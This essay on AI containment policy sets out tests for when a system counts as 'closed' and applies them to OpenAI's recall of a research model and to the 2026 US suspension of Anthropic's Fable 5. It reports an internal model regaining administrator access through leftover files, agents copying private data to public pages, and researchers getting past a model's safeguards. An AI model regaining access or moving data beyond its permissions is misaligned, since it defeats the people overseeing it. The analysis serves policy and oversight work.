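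To apply the copy test, a regulator has to define "derived". A student model trained on a million of the system's answers clearly counts, while a model trained on billions of web pages that happened to include one of the system's proofs clearly doesn't. The regulator would have to choose a threshold between these, and companies would aim to stay just under it.

A company can pass the user test by adding names to the list, so the test is worth little unless someone else has to approve the list.

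The effects test depends on what "check" and "undo" mean. "Check" has to cover what people could do with an output as well as whether it is correct. Otherwise, a correct method for breaking a widely used encryption system would pass. "Undo" has to apply to consequences, because withdrawing a document doesn't make its readers forget it. A system fails the test only if people can neither check its outputs nor undo their consequences. A design for a permanent bridge passes because people can inspect it before they build, and an unexplained warehouse layout passes because they can move the shelves back.

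### Four hard cases

| Case | Reach test | Copy test | User test | Effects test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes an offline model's proofs | Closed | Closed, unless someone trains a model on the proofs | Closed | Closed for proofs that people have checked, doubtful for the rest |
| A sealed model's answers train a public model | Closed | Open | Closed | Open |
| A company shares a model with fifty vetted firms | Open if it works on the firms' machines | Closed if the company keeps the weights | Closed if no login leaks | Depends on what the firms do with it |
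| A site's chief scientist resigns | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

A regulator who relied on the reach, copy or user test would usually leave the offline model alone. One who used the effects test would want somebody to check the proofs before publication, which OpenAI had not finished doing when it published its 722 manuscripts. Requiring that check seems excessive for most mathematics, because although a false proof can waste months of other people's work, they can discard whatever they built on it. It would make more sense to require advance review only in fields where a result has an immediate practical use, such as cryptography.

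The choice of test matters most when a sealed model trains a public one. Nobody outside can log in to the sealed model and it cannot contact anyone, so a regulator using the reach or user test would have no reason to act. Under the copy test, the regulator would treat the public model as related to the sealed one, give it the same safety tests, and ask for records of which training examples the sealed model wrote. The copy test can be too harsh, since a weak public model may have none of the sealed model's dangerous abilities. Testing the public model can show whether it does. Such testing is less reliable for hidden traits, which subliminal learning can pass on through harmless-looking text, so the case also fails the effects test.

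With the fifty firms, the answer depends on where "outside" begins. If the boundary runs around the developer's data centre, the model crosses it whenever an engineer at one of the firms lets it work on the firm's own software. If the boundary runs around all fifty firms, the model stays inside, but the boundary is now only as good as the worst of their networks. Suppose each firm has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, and the firms' failures are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is

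1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A regulator using the user test should therefore ask for a list of people instead of firms, and for a way to cut off one firm without disrupting the others. Under the effects test, the firms would also have to keep old versions of any software the model changed, so that they could restore them.

The chief scientist's resignation passes all four tests once the site has closed her account. She has no weights or login and isn't an output, but she knows how to build a similar system. If the site exists to keep a rival from catching up, her departure may be the worst thing that happens to it all year. It matters less if the site's purpose is to contain a dangerous machine, because a new employer would need thousands of chips and a lot of time to build another one using her knowledge.

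Separate rules on departures, such as paid leave and changing any defences the scientist knew about, are a better answer to this than counting knowledge as a kind of copy. If knowledge counted as a copy, every site would stop being closed at its first resignation, and a government could prevent that only by stopping people from leaving their jobs. But the case does show that people can leave a site with the ability to make a similar system, even if the system itself never leaves.

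### Whether any useful output ends closure

Someone could reasonably reject all four tests as too lenient. On the strict view, a system stops being closed as soon as it produces anything useful, because an output is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Chalmers's remark that a leakproof system would be pointless leads naturally to this view. A company can't get around the strict view by adjusting a threshold, and the view fits the fact that even a one-word answer can have large effects.

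The strict view fails to distinguish between very different systems. An oracle that picks one of five approved contractors would count as open, as would an agent with administrator access to half the internet. A regulator who had to treat them alike could only ban both or allow both, and a company would gain nothing by building the safer one. Armstrong thought oracles were safer than general AI systems, but the strict view's classification doesn't reflect that difference.

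Its defenders can reply that they are making a point about the word "closed", not proposing a rule for inspectors. OpenAI described its July tests as "highly isolated", and a reader could easily have thought this meant nothing could get out. If companies couldn't call any useful system closed, they would have to say what leaves it and who checks. That is a good reply, and good advice for anyone who writes press releases, but an inspector can't use it to decide what to permit.

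On the graded view, closure depends on how quickly a system's outputs change things outside and how easily people can reverse the changes. Most academic defenders of containment seem to hold something like this view. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted containers for testing dangerous systems, and Yampolskiy hoped containment would give researchers a little more time, but neither purpose requires containment to be perfect.

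Defenders of containment on AI safety forums also argue that an AI whose goals are only partly right could still be catastrophic, while a container that only partly works still gains time. They add that a well-contained system could be enormously useful even if its goals were somewhat wrong. The comparison slightly overstates the value of partial containment, because a container that mostly works gains time only if whatever got through was minor.

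Some simple arithmetic shows why reversibility deserves more weight than speed. Suppose people start using r outputs a day, and reviewers take t days to check each one and reverse it if necessary. The number of unchecked outputs in use at any moment is

N = r × t

If each of the forty researchers on the imaginary cluster takes out one file a day and review takes five days, 200 unchecked files are in use at any time. Halving the number of files or the review time halves that figure, and it stays there. But if a fraction q of the outputs change something that nobody can reverse, the permanent changes after d days number

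q × r × d

This total keeps growing. With q at 1 per cent, the cluster makes 146 permanent changes in its first year, even if the reviewers never miss anything.

Most of those 146 changes would probably be harmless, but one output could do nearly all the damage, and an average rate would hide it. This is the best argument against the graded view. An agent capable of strategy might also choose the most damaging output on purpose, as Schroeder de Witt warned. People can be wrong about what is reversible, too. In May 2026 a few notes in a package store must have looked very easy to delete, but models that trained while the notes were in use kept the habit after OpenAI rebuilt the store.

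Someone who holds the graded view can answer by grading each type of output by the worst it could plausibly do, and treating a change as permanent until somebody has shown how to reverse it. The choice between five contractors would still be approved quickly, while a program meant for strangers' computers would have to wait. This approach depends on people being able to tell which type an output belongs to, so it fails when a harmful output looks ordinary. The strict view doesn't help people spot such outputs either.

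The graded view is more useful for nearly every decision a regulator has to make, except those about the weights. A strict rule makes sense for the weights because an outsider who gets one complete copy can make any number of others, and no amount of review can recover them.

### OpenAI's attempt to withdraw a research model

If closure depends so much on reversibility, it matters whether anyone can close a system again after it has got out. OpenAI tried to do this with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. It wrote that by 23 July its staff had reported that all work on the model's family was shut down, and had locked down the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July staff found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down.

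A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Developers save them regularly during training so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run, and one project can leave many of them in different folders. A checkpoint can often run as a standalone model. OpenAI described the one it found as "low-traffic", so something was presumably still using it six days after the reported shutdown.

Conditions for a recall were nearly ideal. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used the research model. As far as anyone has reported, every copy was on the company's own machines, and nobody was trying to hide one. OpenAI still took ten days from the start of the response on 19 July to find the last known checkpoint. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the "available" copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. The word "available"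 leaves room for copies that OpenAI didn't know about and so couldn't remove.

OpenAI applied something close to the copy test to itself when it included derived models. It did not say how it decided what counted as derived, and the boundary is not obvious. For example, the separate internal model that used leftover files to regain administrator access on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. OpenAI pointed out that the two had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. That is a fair reason to treat them differently, but a rule that counted every related model as derived would have covered Astra.

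Locking up the weights also did nothing about the private Hugging Face data that the agents had already copied to public pages. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but deleting the pages would not delete any copies of private files that strangers had already downloaded.

### Who ordered the June suspension

A month earlier, a government had tried to restrict two models that were already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was switching off both models for everyone.

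The order to suspend access to Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, but attributes it only to "the US government". Just Security, a legal publication, noted that the government had not made the order public, but reporters saw copies. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, identifies it as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick later confirmed this in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, announcing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

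The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models anywhere in the world, but it did not order Anthropic to switch them off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for Americans as well.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. It later said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code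 showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

Commerce had in effect applied a user test, with membership in the group based on nationality. Its earlier position was closer to a copy test. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The law firm also reports that one of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

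Members of Congress could not tell how Commerce had made the decision either. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two members from each party asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models could do the same things, and who could restore access. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had testified that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

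On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The arrangement was the same as with the fifty vetted firms, except that the government decided who was on the list. That fixes one weakness of the user test, because the company can't add names itself. But a hospital or power company that relied on the model could lose access overnight, for reasons nobody had to publish.

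Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### What the suspension could not recall

The suspension stopped people from using the models because customers sent their requests to servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had let people download the weights, a letter to the company would not have stopped them from using the copies they already had.

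Anthropic objected to "recalling" a model that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The word is misleading in one respect, because customers kept everything the models had made for them in three days, including any code they had already put into their products. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could have searched that data for dangerous answers, but it could not have taken those answers back.

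Some people seem to have kept the answers deliberately. Glint Research published what it described as raw logs of Fable 5 at work, collected "before it was taken away". ThakiCloud's *Fable-5-traces*, a blog post about using the logs to train small models, reports 4,665 training examples from 60 sessions. The dataset *Fable-5 SFT* contains 4,659 of Fable 5's answers, formatted for training another model. In *Parable*, AnkitAI offers open models it says it trained on logs from Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

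These are the uploaders' own claims, and *Fable-5 SFT* gets the date of the suspension wrong by ten days. Even if the logs are genuine, there are few of them. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting over thirty times as many exchanges with Claude. A model trained on fewer than 5,000 examples probably picked up some of Fable 5's habits and little of its skill. By the copy test, though, Fable 5 had derived models outside Anthropic that the order could not affect. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence but did not cover logs that other people had already saved.

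The two cases suggest that the number of users has little to do with how hard it is to close a system again. Anthropic could announce a cut-off for all its customers the day the order arrived, because they all depended on servers it could switch off. OpenAI needed more than a week to find all the known versions of a model that only a few researchers had used, because the checkpoints were scattered across its clusters.

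A company could prepare for this by keeping a register of every checkpoint and every model trained on its outputs, then practising a recall on a harmless model and timing it. A regulator could ask for the result before the company trains anything dangerous. If the practice recall takes ten days, the regulator will know roughly how long a dangerous model might keep running after someone orders a recall.
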